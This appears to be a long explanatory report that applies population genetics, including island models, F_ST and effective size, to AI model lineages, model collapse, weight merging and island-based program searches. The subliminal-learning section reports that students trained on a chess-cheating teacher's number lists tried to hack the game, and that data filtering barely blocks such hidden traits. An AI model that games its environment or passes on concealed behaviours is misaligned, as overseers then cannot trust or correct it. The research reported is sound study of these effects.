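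Developers can avoid hitchhiking by copying a technique without the weights. A published method for making models more honest could spread on its own merits, regardless of which model was most capable. So the objection is strongest for traits that developers can test and transfer separately, and weakest for habits that are hard to detect or to separate from the rest of the weights.

### Wright's case for subdivision

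Wright thought that drift in small demes could benefit a species. Selection moves a population toward the best nearby combination of genes. If every path to a better combination starts with a harmful change, selection alone will keep the population where it is. In 1932 Wright called for "some trial and error mechanism on a grand scale" that would let species reach such combinations.

Wright proposed the shifting balance theory to explain how a species could move from one fitness peak to a higher one. In the first phase, drift carries a small deme down into a fitness valley, against selection. In the second, selection within the deme takes it up a higher peak on the other side. In the third, the fitter deme sends out more migrants and converts the rest of the species.

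Deme size is critical in the first phase. Suppose two changes each reduce fitness by 5% alone but are useful together. A single carrier of the first change has a 6% chance of taking over a deme of 10, but only about a one in 210,000 chance of taking over a deme of 100. A species divided into many small demes can therefore reach combinations that a large mixed population almost never would.

Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, accept that the first two phases can occur under some conditions, but doubt that they are often needed, because the environment may change and remove the fitness valley, or a ridge may lead around it. They also think Wright underestimated ordinary selection. In 1922, he argued that selecting individual guinea pigs for resistance to tuberculosis would achieve little, because external conditions caused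 about 70% of the variation. Later experiments showed that selection works well on many traits of this kind.

Their main objection is to the third phase. In a sexual species, migrants from the higher peak mate with the locals, and their offspring inherit broken combinations and do worse than either parent. The better combination can therefore stop spreading at any barrier that reduces migration. A complex adaptation is also hard to assemble if its parts arise in different demes. In their model of selection, drift and migration, an intermediate migration rate sometimes gave the highest average fitness, as Wright had expected, but only within a limited range of conditions. They concluded that the theory is not an important explanation of adaptation.

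Steven Peck and colleagues replied in 1998 with a theoretical argument that the third phase could happen more often than the critics allowed. The same year, Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight pointed to evidence that species are subdivided, that genes interact and that selection among groups works. Coyne, Barton and Turelli answered in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?* (2000) that the theory needs a particular combination of these processes, so finding each separately is not enough.

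They also disputed one of Wade and Goodnight's best examples, in which a breeder selected whole cages of hens for egg production. Wade and Goodnight wrote that this had succeeded where selecting individual hens had failed, but the experiment did not select individual hens. It compared the caged groups with unselected hens that lived alone, and the groups improved mainly because the hens pecked each other less and survived better.

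The rejoinder is convincing about the hens and about how much Wright's theory has to assume. It is less convincing as a case against a modest role for subdivision, because Wright made the stronger claim that most adaptation worked this way. A reviewer in the University of Maryland's *Evolution in Subdivided Populations* complains that the critics spent too much effort on Wright's original intentions and too little on the most developed version of the theory. The critique was still influential. Coyne recalls in *Teaching Evolution* that it led Wright's colleague James Crow to give up the theory, but admits he is a biased judge of its impact.

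Several of the critics' objections are weaker for AI developers. A developer that adopts another's weights gets the whole combination of traits intact, although merging two models could break it up. Drift is also less necessary, because a developer can make two changes at once without releasing the inferior version that has only one of them.

A simpler argument for subdivision remains, which Coyne and colleagues accept as a possibility. When demes have settled on different combinations, selection has more variation to act on, whether drift or selection made them different. Programmers split some automated searches into islands for the same reason, and separate developers can likewise pursue different designs. The benefit depends on keeping the designs separate long enough to find out which is better.

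Servajean and colleagues studied the trade-off between speed and quality in simulated fitness landscapes with many peaks. They compared arrangements of demes (local subpopulations), such as a star, in which a central deme exchanges migrants with all the others. Selection is weaker if the center sends out more migrants than it receives. In most landscapes, populations with weaker selection took longer to reach a first peak, but that peak was higher on average. Their average fitness was lower in the long run because they were also more likely to lose good genetic combinations by chance.

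## Tests in animals and microbes

Biologists have compared this theory with natural populations whose demes they can count, and with bacteria in linked cultures. *Daphnia magna*, a water flea that lives in rock pools on islands off southwestern Finland, is probably the closest living parallel to a developer that starts all its copies from one file. A single animal that reaches an empty pool can fill it with clones of itself.

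The pools hold about 300 liters on average, and many freeze solid in winter or dry out in summer. Researchers have visited them twice a year since 1982, so they know roughly when each population began. About a fifth of the pools contain *Daphnia*. Each year about 20% of these populations die out and colonists settle about 5% of the empty pools, so about 4% of all pools lose a population and a similar number gain one. About nine in ten new populations have a single founder.

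In *Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* (2022), Angst, Ameline and colleagues sequenced DNA from 60 of these populations, aiming for 50 animals from each pool. For comparison, they sequenced 102 animals from a Swiss lake whose population is at least 60 years old and numbers more than 10 million.

### Pools with one founder

In Slatkin's migrant pool model, $F_{ST}$ among new demes is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of haploid founders. A *Daphnia* carries two copies of each gene, so a single founder counts as $k = 2$, and $F_{ST}$ should be 0.5. Angst and colleagues found an average of 0.49 between populations up to two years old, 0.35 between those aged two to 15 years, and 0.36 between older ones. One would expect this decline if immigrants gradually make the pools more alike.

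The match with 0.5 may be partly luck. The prediction of 0.5 assumes that the founder's two gene copies are unrelated, but a founder whose parents both lived in one old pool would have related copies. With an $F_{ST}$ of 0.36 among old pools, the expected value for new ones would then be $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.36$, or 0.68. Immigrants that arrived within the first two years could have lowered this value, especially since earlier experiments in these pools found that the offspring of immigrants and residents have an advantage. A second statistical method gave an average $F_{ST}$ of only 0.06 for the same pools, and in that analysis a pool's isolation mattered but its age did not. The data therefore support the founder effect but leave its size uncertain.

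Diversity inside the pools was low. Two gene copies from the same pool differed at about 6 in 10,000 DNA positions on average, compared with 15 in 10,000 in the lake. Older pools and pools with close neighbors were more diverse.

Some of the missing diversity lies between the pools. For example, if $F_{ST}$ between two pools is 0.4, copies from different pools differ at about $6/(1 - 0.4) = 10$ in 10,000 positions. By that measure, the whole system has about two thirds of the lake's diversity, while a typical pool has two fifths.

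Pool volume, a rough guide to how many animals a pool can hold, accounted for only about 6% of the variation in diversity. The theory predicts this when founding events and immigration matter more than the number of individuals in each local population.

Even the lake's effective size is much smaller than its census size. Two gene copies differed at 20 in 10,000 positions where a mutation doesn't change a protein. At the mutation rate Angst and colleagues used in their simulations, one in 100 million per generation, this implies an average coalescence time of about 100,000 generations. The lake contains at least 20 million gene copies, so $N_e$ is at most 0.5% of the census. This illustration assumes that the lake population has been isolated and constant in size, which is doubtful.

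### Weaker selection in the pools

Mutations that change a protein are often harmful, and effective selection keeps them rare compared with silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged. In the lake, the diversity of protein-changing mutations was about half that of silent ones. The ratio was higher in the pools, and highest in the isolated ones. Angst and colleagues got the same pattern when they simulated populations of different sizes with harmful mutations, but not when they made all mutations neutral.

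The evidence that useful mutations also spread less well is weaker. The estimated rate of adaptive change rose with diversity, as expected, but it was negative even in the lake, and a true rate can't be negative. Angst and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to slightly harmful mutations. They also compared the pools with only one lake, which was in another country, so its separate history could explain some of the differences.

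The pools still go through bottlenecks less often than AI developers do. A population with a 20% chance of dying each year lasts about five years on average. At eight generations a year, that is 40 generations between foundings, so $e$ is about 0.025 per generation. With $k = 2$, the limit $k/e$ on the effective size within a pool is about 80 gene copies. For a developer, the limit is 1, because it starts again from one individual every generation, which no natural deme in these studies does.

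### Beetles with many founders

The most direct test of the formulas comes from *Phalacrus substriatus*, a small fungus-eating beetle. Ingvarsson (1997), in *Extinction-Recolonization Dynamics in the Mycophagous Beetle Phalacrus substriatus*, followed 50 local populations for four years and recorded which died out and which sites beetles recolonized. Marking and recapturing beetles gave estimates of population size, migration and the number of founders.

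From these field data, the theory predicted an $F_{ST}$ of 0.070, and the value measured from seven variable genes was 0.077. This match is stronger evidence than the fit of a formula to genetic data, because the prediction came mainly from counting and tracking beetles. The theory also correctly predicted the effect of turnover. The founders of a typical population carried 8 gene copies, well below the threshold $1 + 2Nm$ of about 17, so refounding should make the demes less alike. Young populations did differ more from one another, with an $F_{ST}$ of 0.090 compared with 0.059 for old ones.

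Ingvarsson calculated that turnover cut the effective size of the whole system by about 55%. The 2003 correction to Slatkin's equations recalculated this figure, and did the same for the forked fungus beetle, *Bolitotherus cornutus*, using Whitlock's 1992 estimates. The table counts gene copies, two per beetle, to fit the haploid formulas.

| | *Bolitotherus cornutus* | *Phalacrus substriatus* |
|---|---|---|
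| Gene copies per population, $N$ | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| Migration rate, $m$ | 0.31 | 0.366 |
| Replacement rate, $e$ | 0.1 | 0.255 |
| Gene copies among founders, $k$ | 10.6 | 8 |
| Chance that two founders share a source, $\varphi$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $N_e$ as a share of the census | 0.67–0.72 | 0.35–0.40 |

The lower figure in each range assumes that founders go through an extra round of reproduction when they arrive. *Phalacrus* loses more of its effective size mainly because its populations die out two and a half times as often.

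These reductions are moderate, given that a tenth or a quarter of all populations die out each generation. One reason is that the founders carry a third to a half as many gene copies as a full population, so a founding is only a mild bottleneck. Another is that about a third of the beetles are migrants, which keeps $F_{ST}$ low, so most variants in a population that dies out also exist elsewhere.

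The same formula gives a much lower ratio of effective size to census size when populations are large. If each *Phalacrus* population had a million gene copies instead of 22, with the other values unchanged, $N_e$ per population would rise only from about 8 to 18. If a single gene copy also founded each new population, $N_e$ would be 2.6, or about 1/380,000 of the census.

The beetle data therefore support the direction of the effect and give its rough size for small demes with several founders. They can't confirm the far larger reductions calculated for AI developers, which rest on the same mathematics at values of $k/N$ that no one has observed in beetles. The genetic data tested the predicted $F_{ST}$, but the effective size of the whole system, $N_e$, was calculated from the formula and not measured directly.

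A companion study, *Hierarchical genetic structure and effective population sizes in Phalacrus substriatus* (Ingvarsson and Olsson, 1997), estimated effective sizes at smaller scales. Effective size averaged 21% of census size for local populations, but was between 75% and 98% for islands that each contained several of them. Ingvarsson and Olsson attributed the low values at least partly to turnover. Multiplying the 21% by the reduction in the table would therefore be wrong, because it could count the same turnover twice.

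### Fish below a waterfall

In the Upper Humber River in Newfoundland, seven linked lakes contain Atlantic salmon, brook trout and Arctic charr. Two of the lakes lie above waterfalls that fish can't climb, so migration there goes mostly one way. In *Contemporary effective population and metapopulation size (Ne and meta-Ne)*, Gomez-Uchida, Palstra and colleagues (2013) estimated the effective size of each local population from its genes and combined these estimates under up to seven models of how the lakes are connected.

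The simplest model adds up the local effective sizes. Five others, including Wright's island model, gave totals close to that sum. The remaining model uses a separate migration rate for each direction between each pair of lakes, and it gave a much lower total for both salmon and trout. In each species, this total was about the same as the effective size of a single population in a lake above the larger waterfall.

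Whitlock and Barton's theory predicts this for a population with one main source. In charr, which had more balanced migration, the total effective size instead fell between those of the smallest and largest local populations, although only three lakes had enough samples.

The agreement among the other six models is weak evidence against the seventh, because their results could not have differed much. $F_{ST}$ was 0.20 for salmon, 0.08 for trout and 0.02 for charr, so Wright's formula, $nN/(1 - F_{ST})$, can raise the total above the simple sum by at most 25%. Several of the models also assume that all lakes contribute equally, which the waterfalls make unlikely.

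The absolute sizes are much less certain than this comparison. The program that estimated the local sizes started from an assumed maximum of 2,000, but about a third of its estimates for trout and two thirds of those for charr exceeded it. A second method gave finite estimates for only about half of the local populations. The study shows that the choice of model can matter more than the number of fish, but it provides little evidence about refounding because Gomez-Uchida and colleagues assumed that local extinctions were rare.

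### A useful mutant in four linked cultures

In the laboratory, researchers can set the migration rates. In *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in groups of four cultures. Some groups formed a star, with one culture in the center and three around it. In the others, all four cultures exchanged cells with one another.

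Each culture began with about 10 million cells per milliliter. One outer culture also received an antibiotic-resistant mutant at about 10,000 cells per milliliter, and a low dose of the antibiotic gave the mutant an advantage of about 20%. Every day the researchers mixed in migrants and moved a small sample of each culture to fresh medium, where it grew a hundredfold.

The effect of the network depended on the migration rate:

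- At 20% and 30%, the mutant spread faster when all cultures were connected.
- At 1% and 10%, there was no clear difference.
- At 0.01% and 0.001%, it spread slightly faster in the star, but the lead disappeared by the fifth or sixth day.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the star's lead to its gathering of migrants in the center. When migration is rare, the mutant first takes over the outer culture where it started. That culture then sends a steady supply of mutants to the center, where they are less likely to die out by chance than if they were spread over three cultures. In another experiment with smaller cultures, where chance matters more, the lead was larger and lasted longer.

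The experiment measured speed, so it doesn't contradict Maruyama's result that subdivision doesn't change a useful variant's chance of fixation when migration is balanced. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, showed that the experiment could hardly have detected a change in that chance. The mutants were so numerous and had such a large advantage that they took over in every one of their simulations. Even if each of 10,000 mutants had only a 1% chance of leaving lasting descendants, the chance that all of them failed would be about $10^{-44}$.

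Their model also failed to reproduce the star's lead under the experiment's conditions, and they suspect that another factor was involved. The explanation should therefore be treated with caution, though the lead itself appeared in several of the experiments.

Abbara and colleagues propose a better test, with five demes of only 100 cells, a very small advantage for the mutant and one deme full of mutants at the start. In a star whose center sends out far more migrants than it takes in, they predict that the mutant would take over in 38% of cases overall, compared with 86% if all demes were equally connected. Abbara and Bitbol predicted this drop for frequent, unequal migration. Within the star, the mutant would succeed in 96% of cases if it started in the center but only 23% if it started in an outer deme. About 16 repeats of each arrangement should be enough to detect the drop, although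 each repeat could take hundreds of transfers.

In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Chakraborty, Kassen and Desai (2026) ran a longer experiment in which useful mutations could arise anywhere. It lasted about 100 generations and used 64 groups of four cultures, divided between the two networks, two population sizes and two migration rates. In the star networks, three times as many migrants moved toward the center as away from it.

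The network made no difference in the large cultures, but in the small ones the stars adapted up to 1.5 times as fast, whatever the migration rate. The evidence was clear for the density the bacteria reached but borderline for their growth rate. The small stars also acquired mutations in the same genes more consistently, perhaps because the most useful mutations were less likely to get lost.

Neither standard theory fits these results well. Wright-Fisher models predict that the connected network will almost always adapt fastest. Moran models allow a star to favor useful mutants, but predict that these mutants will spread much more slowly than they did here. The results do agree with the general expectation that the shape of the network matters more when populations are small.

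Even the small cultures started each day with about 100,000 cells per milliliter, so mutants and ordinary cells could compete within each culture. The proposed advantage of the star depends on that competition, because a mutant has to become common in one culture before it can supply the center with migrants. Copies of a single model file don't compete in this way, so if a hub among AI developers helped useful traits spread, it would be for a different reason.

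## Experiments with populations of AI models

Researchers can breed AI models in the laboratory much as they breed bacteria, except that they can also choose the parent models that each model learns from. They decide when a lineage ends, and most of the models are small. These experiments can therefore show how a given kind of inheritance affects a population, but not how common that kind of inheritance is among developers.

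### Drift with a bias

Gilestro tested how closely real networks that learn from their parent models' output follow the theory of drift. Gilestro first ran a Wright-Fisher simulation in which a model's knowledge is a list of items with frequencies, and the individuals are the samples that a child model draws from its parent's list. Gilestro then ran the same loop with trained neural networks.

The networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the simulation did because they gave some probability to items they had never seen, a form of smoothing. Some of the variety they kept was spurious. A network that generates images favored its most common outputs and lost variety faster than the simulation. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit, and after 15 generations of learning only from its predecessor's drawings, it could draw only one kind.

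Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one parameter to the simulation in each case, a mutation rate for the smoothing networks and a sharpening factor for the image network. Unlike drift, these biases don't shrink as the sample grows. A network that overproduces common outputs would lose rare ones even with unlimited training data, so a small bias could matter more than drift for a developer with a very large training set.

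Even without a bias, a large effective size is no protection for rare variants. Riis derives an effective size for a body of text in which models replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the words each generation. The version given earlier treats the text that remains as a perfect miniature of the whole. Riis's appendix drops this assumption, so chance also affects which words remain. If the corpus has $C$ words, the new words add $\alpha p(1-p)/C$ to the variance of a word's frequency $p$, and the choice of remaining words adds $\alpha(1-\alpha)p(1-p)/C$. In haploid form, the effective size is therefore

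$$N_e = \frac{C}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}.$$

For example, if 120,000 new words replace half of a 240,000-word corpus, $N_e$ is 320,000 instead of the 480,000 that the simpler version gives.

Riis used a model that predicts each word from the previous two to replace all of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, about 4 million words, in each of 12 generations. Only 47% of the distinct words and 21% of the distinct three-word sequences survived. If the model had drawn each word independently, $N_e$ would have been 4 million, and 12 generations of drift would have removed only 0.0003% of the diversity $H$. Riis found slightly larger losses for Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, whose corpora are smaller. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text at a time, 86% of Doyle's vocabulary survived.

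$H$ depends mostly on common words, so it can stay almost constant while half the vocabulary disappears. Under pure drift, a word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation and about an 86% chance within 12 generations, however large the corpus is. Likewise, if $N_e$ among AI developers were large, common differences between models would last a long time, but rare habits could still disappear quickly.

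Developers also filter their training text, which neutral drift leaves out. Riis proves that the effect depends on the filter. If publishers pass on whatever models generate, the text gradually loses any structure that a model with a short context can't reproduce. If they reward quality or correctness, some of that structure can persist indefinitely.

### How much fresh data a lineage needs

Gilestro's short formula, $2r/(2r+1)$, for the share of diversity that $r$ real samples preserve holds only when generated samples far outnumber real ones. The full formula follows from the usual argument about pairs.

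Suppose a child learns from $M$ generated samples and $r$ real ones, and pick two items at random from what it has learned. They may go back to the same sample, in which case they match. With probability $M(M-1)/(M+r)^2$, they go back to two different generated samples and differ as often as two of the parent's items, which is $H$. Otherwise, they go back to two different samples of which at least one is real, and on average they differ as often as two items of real data, which is $H^*$. At equilibrium the child is as diverse as its parent, so

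$$H = H^* \, \frac{r(2M+r-1)}{M+2Mr+r^2}.$$

Gilestro's simulations matched the formula to within 0.5%.

Ten real samples keep 95% of the diversity, but they are too few to protect a particular rare item. An item with frequency $p$ in the real data appears among $r$ real samples with probability of about $1 - e^{-rp}$. If it makes up one in ten thousand items, ten samples include it in only 0.1% of generations, while ten thousand samples include it in 63%. Even when the samples include the item, it may be missing from the training data that the child model produces for the next generation.

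Real data helped in all of Gilestro's trained networks, but the benefit came more gradually than in the simulation. The image network needed about 10% real data to keep all 30 kinds of digit, while 5% was enough to keep most of the diversity in the simulation. Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's bias toward common outputs.

By this formula, a developer that adds millions of real documents at each release would keep nearly all the common variety in its models' knowledge, but not habits that appear only in model-written data.

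### Dividing the data among several models

Each experiment so far has involved a single line of descent. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) compared populations of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models, all of which began as copies of one pretrained model. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among the models, trained each model on its own part, and had each generate new text. They then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it among the models again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

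Hodel and West measured performance by perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The single model did best at first because it had the most training data, but it deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started out worse and improved over time. Averaged over the first three rounds, a single model did best in the OPT family. Averaged over all ten rounds, a population of four did best in both the OPT and GPT-2 families.

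The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and kept rising when the experiment was extended to 20 rounds. It also rose with model size. Over ten rounds, the best number was 4 for models with 125 million parameters and 16, the largest number tested, for models with 350 million. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text helped the single model most but hardly changed which number was best.

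Drift is probably not the main cause of the decline. In the main experiment, the models generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling at random, which creates a bias toward common outputs like the one in Gilestro's image network. The results don't isolate the benefit of having several lineages, because 16 models each get a sixteenth of the data, and once the generated text is poor, training on less of it may itself do less harm. Hodel and West checked several such explanations and concluded that none could fully account for the results. When they gave the population more data instead of dividing a fixed amount, the single model could lose even its early advantage.

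In terms of the island model, the weights in this experiment are completely separate, but the data is almost completely mixed. With four models, 75% of each model's training text comes from the others, and with 16 models, 94% does. The main experiment doesn't include a comparison where several models each train only on their own text, so it can't show whether isolating the data would help or hurt. For developers, the experiment supports maintaining several lineages even when they all learn from a common pool of model-written text.

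Hodel and West describe each population by its effective number of models,

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the share of model $i$. When all shares are equal, as in their experiment, $D$ is simply the number of models. As an illustration with unequal shares, suppose there are eight developers and one runs half of all copies, while the other seven split the rest equally. Then $D$ is 5.3. If the largest developer runs 90%, $D$ is 1.7.

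Unlike $N_e$, $D$ doesn't account for ancestry. Eight models have a $D$ of 8 whether developers fine-tuned them from the same file last week or built them independently. $D$ is useful for measuring how many models contribute now, but not for predicting how long their differences will last.

### Hidden traits pass most easily between relatives

Hodel and West's models exchanged text about the subjects the researchers tested them on. But a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

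*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for studying subliminal learning. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. The researcher discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers and trains a student model on 10,000 of the rest. In many cases, the student names cats as its favorite animal much more often after training than before.

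Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Their explanation was that if two models start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. If the models start from different weights, training on the same numbers need not have that effect.

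Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed answers that mentioned counting or spelling. In the most successful setup, a student from the same Qwen base improved from 27% to 60% accuracy at counting letters. A student from a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron reached 81% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the task.

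More worrying traits can spread the same way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess environment, then trained student models built from the same base model on lists of numbers the teacher generated, along with the probabilities it assigned to possible next numbers. The students tried to hack the game in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the original model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and another family of models, OLMo. But a larger set of experiments by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, shows that a common base isn't strictly necessary. They varied the random starting weights, the training data and its order, and the architecture, mostly in small models,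 and counted how often a student had a stronger preference than every control after training. The table gives their results for training on number lists.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
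| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In both families, transfer was by far the strongest between models derived from the same pretrained model. Sharing only the random starting weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. So for hidden traits, the relevant common ancestor is probably a trained model, and two models that share only their starting weights may behave almost as if they were unrelated.

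Close relatives lost their advantage in a setup where the student wrote text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences then passed about as well between different models as within one. A developer that sees only the finished text of a rival's model doesn't have these probabilities, so the number-list results are a better guide to what it might inherit. Transfer could also be very one-sided. The smallest Pythia model tested passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. The island model assumes a symmetric migration rate, so it would describe such exchanges badly.

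It is uncertain how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on details of the training method and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. But training all the weights doesn't always prevent it, since Tang and colleagues found transfer when they did this with a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect could depend on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 13% without any instructions, close to the original 9%.

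Filtering the data for visible signs of a trait offers limited protection. In Pythia models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random lists that preserved only how often each number appeared. These still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect. Ordinary text may also carry hidden traits to a wider range of models than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

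These results suggest that the rate $d$, at which a trait arrives through data, depends on how closely two models are related. Adopting the same open weights would therefore also make developers' models more likely to pick up each other's hidden traits when they are later trained on each other's output. Continued training might gradually remove this effect, but the number-list experiments don't show how fast.

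### Merging lineages

Merging models by averaging their weights can combine their strengths. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model on different kinds of tasks and merged them. The merged model scored 0.65 overall, compared with 0.59 for the best of the three. On harder tasks with a larger model, averaging only matched the best specialist, at 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. Customers similarly use different developers' models for different jobs, which works only while the specialists remain separate.

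To see what repeated merging does, Gilestro ran three lineages for six generations. All started from the same model of 1.5 billion parameters. In each generation, every lineage learned one of six skills, such as answering science questions, and practiced the ones it had already learned. The lineages took the skills in different orders, so at first each could offer the others something new, but by the end they had all learned the same six. Gilestro compared several rules for merging:

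| Rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge with another current lineage in every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through the second generation, then stop | 0.79 |

Compulsory merging with other current lineages did about as well as no merging for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging was ahead early on but ended no higher than no merging. A single model that learned all six skills also reached 0.80, so the population had nothing to gain in the long run.

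Wright's island model doesn't predict this collapse. It assumes that a migrant does equally well in every deme, so heavy migration makes demes alike without harming them. But a merged model can be worse than both parents if the parents have learned conflicting conventions. For example, one parent may answer a question with two possible answers using "yes" or "no", while the other uses "1" or "2".

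The best evidence that conflict is the problem comes from pairs of small image classifiers. After Gilestro matched up the internal units of two networks trained on the same task from different random starts, they merged almost perfectly. Merging failed when the two networks had learned contradictory labels for the same images, and the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of contradictory labels increased. Networks that had only grown far apart still merged well. After training separately on different classes for 6.4 times the original training period, they scored about 0.50 each, because each had forgotten the other's classes, but the merged network scored 0.955.

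Tests on 39 pairs of language models gave a similar result. The more often two models disagreed on the same questions, the more performance tended to drop when they were merged, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The similarity of their weight changes initially had a stronger correlation with this drop, 0.60, because models with conflicting conventions had also trained on the same questions. When Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without any conflict, the correlation for weight changes fell to 0.03.

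Conflict between skills doesn't fully explain the six-generation collapse. Gilestro repeated the experiment with the two conflicting skills either first or last. The collapse came at about the same time either way, and when those skills came last, it started before they were introduced. Something else that builds up over the generations must play a part, either the amount of training or the number of skills each lineage holds, but the experiment can't separate the two.

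Averaging requires models with the same architecture, so this evidence applies mainly to developers that fine-tune the same open model. These developers can test a merged model before releasing it, and the results under the optional rule show that this check is enough to avoid the collapse. Compulsory merging shows what happens without the check, but a company seems unlikely to keep doing it.

Gilestro also tried a version with replacement, which is closer to the developer model. After each generation, a copy of the best lineage replaced the worst, so $n = 3$, $e = 1/3$ and $k = 1$. If the scores had ranked the lineages at random, two lineages would have had an 87% chance of sharing a founder after five replacements. Yet without merging, final accuracy was 0.804 with replacement and 0.796 without it. Losing a lineage did not reduce accuracy here because the survivors were going to learn every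 skill anyway. Developers have no such fixed curriculum, so this test can't show that they could lose lineages with as little harm.

### Program searches that restart their worst islands

Losing a lineage can be harmful when nobody knows in advance what there is to find, as in automated program searches that use islands.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, FunSearch, which was used to find new constructions in mathematics. FunSearch divides its programs into populations called islands. A language model receives two programs from one island and writes a new one. An automatic test scores the new program, and the system adds it to the same island if it runs correctly. The islands evolve separately, except that the system periodically empties the half whose best programs score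 lowest and restarts each with a copy of one top program from a surviving island.

These resets are an extreme form of extinction and recolonization, with $e = 1/2$ per reset and $k = 1$. Suppose there are ten islands, the half that scores worst is determined by chance, and each founder comes from a survivor chosen at random. Two islands then have a 16% chance per reset of tracing back to the same island, which takes 6.4 resets on average. After 20 resets, about 97% of pairs trace back to the same island. FunSearch generated about a million programs in total, but the number on each island doesn't enter this calculation.

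FunSearch can tolerate such frequent replacement because its language model keeps producing new variants and the test identifies the better ones. Neither prevents a trait that the test doesn't measure from spreading by hitchhiking.

Later systems use gentler methods:

- *FunFuzz* (2026), which searches for software bugs, removes only the lowest-scoring 30% of a weak island's population.
- *Evo-B&B* (2026), which searches for better ways to solve optimization problems, keeps a stagnant island's best member. It adds the best from the whole population and two strong but different ones from other islands.
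- *TIDE* (2026) checks how similar the code on two islands is. If it is very different, the system asks a language model to write a hybrid instead of copying a program across.
- *CodeEvolve* (2025) periodically sends the best programs along fixed routes between islands.

In theory, the gentler resets can preserve some diversity. If four different founders leave equally many descendants, as they might in *Evo-B&B*, $H$ starts at 0.75 instead of the 0 expected with a single founder. Keeping the island's own best member also preserves its old lineage, so such a reset is closer to heavy migration than to replacement.

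*AgenticEvolve* (2026) resembles the AI industry more closely. On each island, an AI agent edits programs and runs experiments. It periodically sees the best programs from neighboring islands and decides whether to use them, much as a developer decides whether to borrow from a competitor. The number of migrants offered may therefore be much larger than the number that leave descendants, and only the second number counts as migration in the theory.

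The contribution of the islands themselves is harder to determine. *LLEMA* (2025), a system that searches for new materials, provides one comparison. When a language model worked with a memory of its earlier attempts, 15.1% of its proposals met all the requirements. In a search with several islands, 29.8% did, and the share of proposals that merely repeated known materials fell from 58% to 25%. But the second search also introduced mutation and crossover, which combines parts of two earlier proposals, so the islands may account for only part of the improvement. A cleaner test would keep the language model, operators and number of proposals the same, and change only the number of islands or how often they exchange proposals.

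## How alike models are within and between developers

The theory predicts an $F_{ST}$ close to 1 among developers, because each developer starts all its copies from one file. Outsiders can't inspect most of those files, but they can ask many released models the same questions and compare the answers. Models from different developers give much more similar answers than this prediction might suggest. This similarity could mean developers copy one another a great deal, but it has other possible explanations.

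### A behavioral version of $F_{ST}$

For answers, diversity $H$ is the probability that two answers to the same question differ. Let $\bar H_{dev}$ be the average of $H$ within each developer, and $H_{all}$ its value when all developers' answers are pooled in equal shares. The behavioral index is

$$F_{beh} = \frac{H_{all} - \bar H_{dev}}{H_{all}}.$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose three developers each run one model, and we ask each model many times to name an animal.

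| Developer | Cat | Dog | Owl | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.34 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.34 |
| C | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.46 |
| All three pooled | 53% | 37% | 10% | 0.57 |

The average within developers is 0.38, so the index is (0.57 − 0.38)/0.57, or 0.33.

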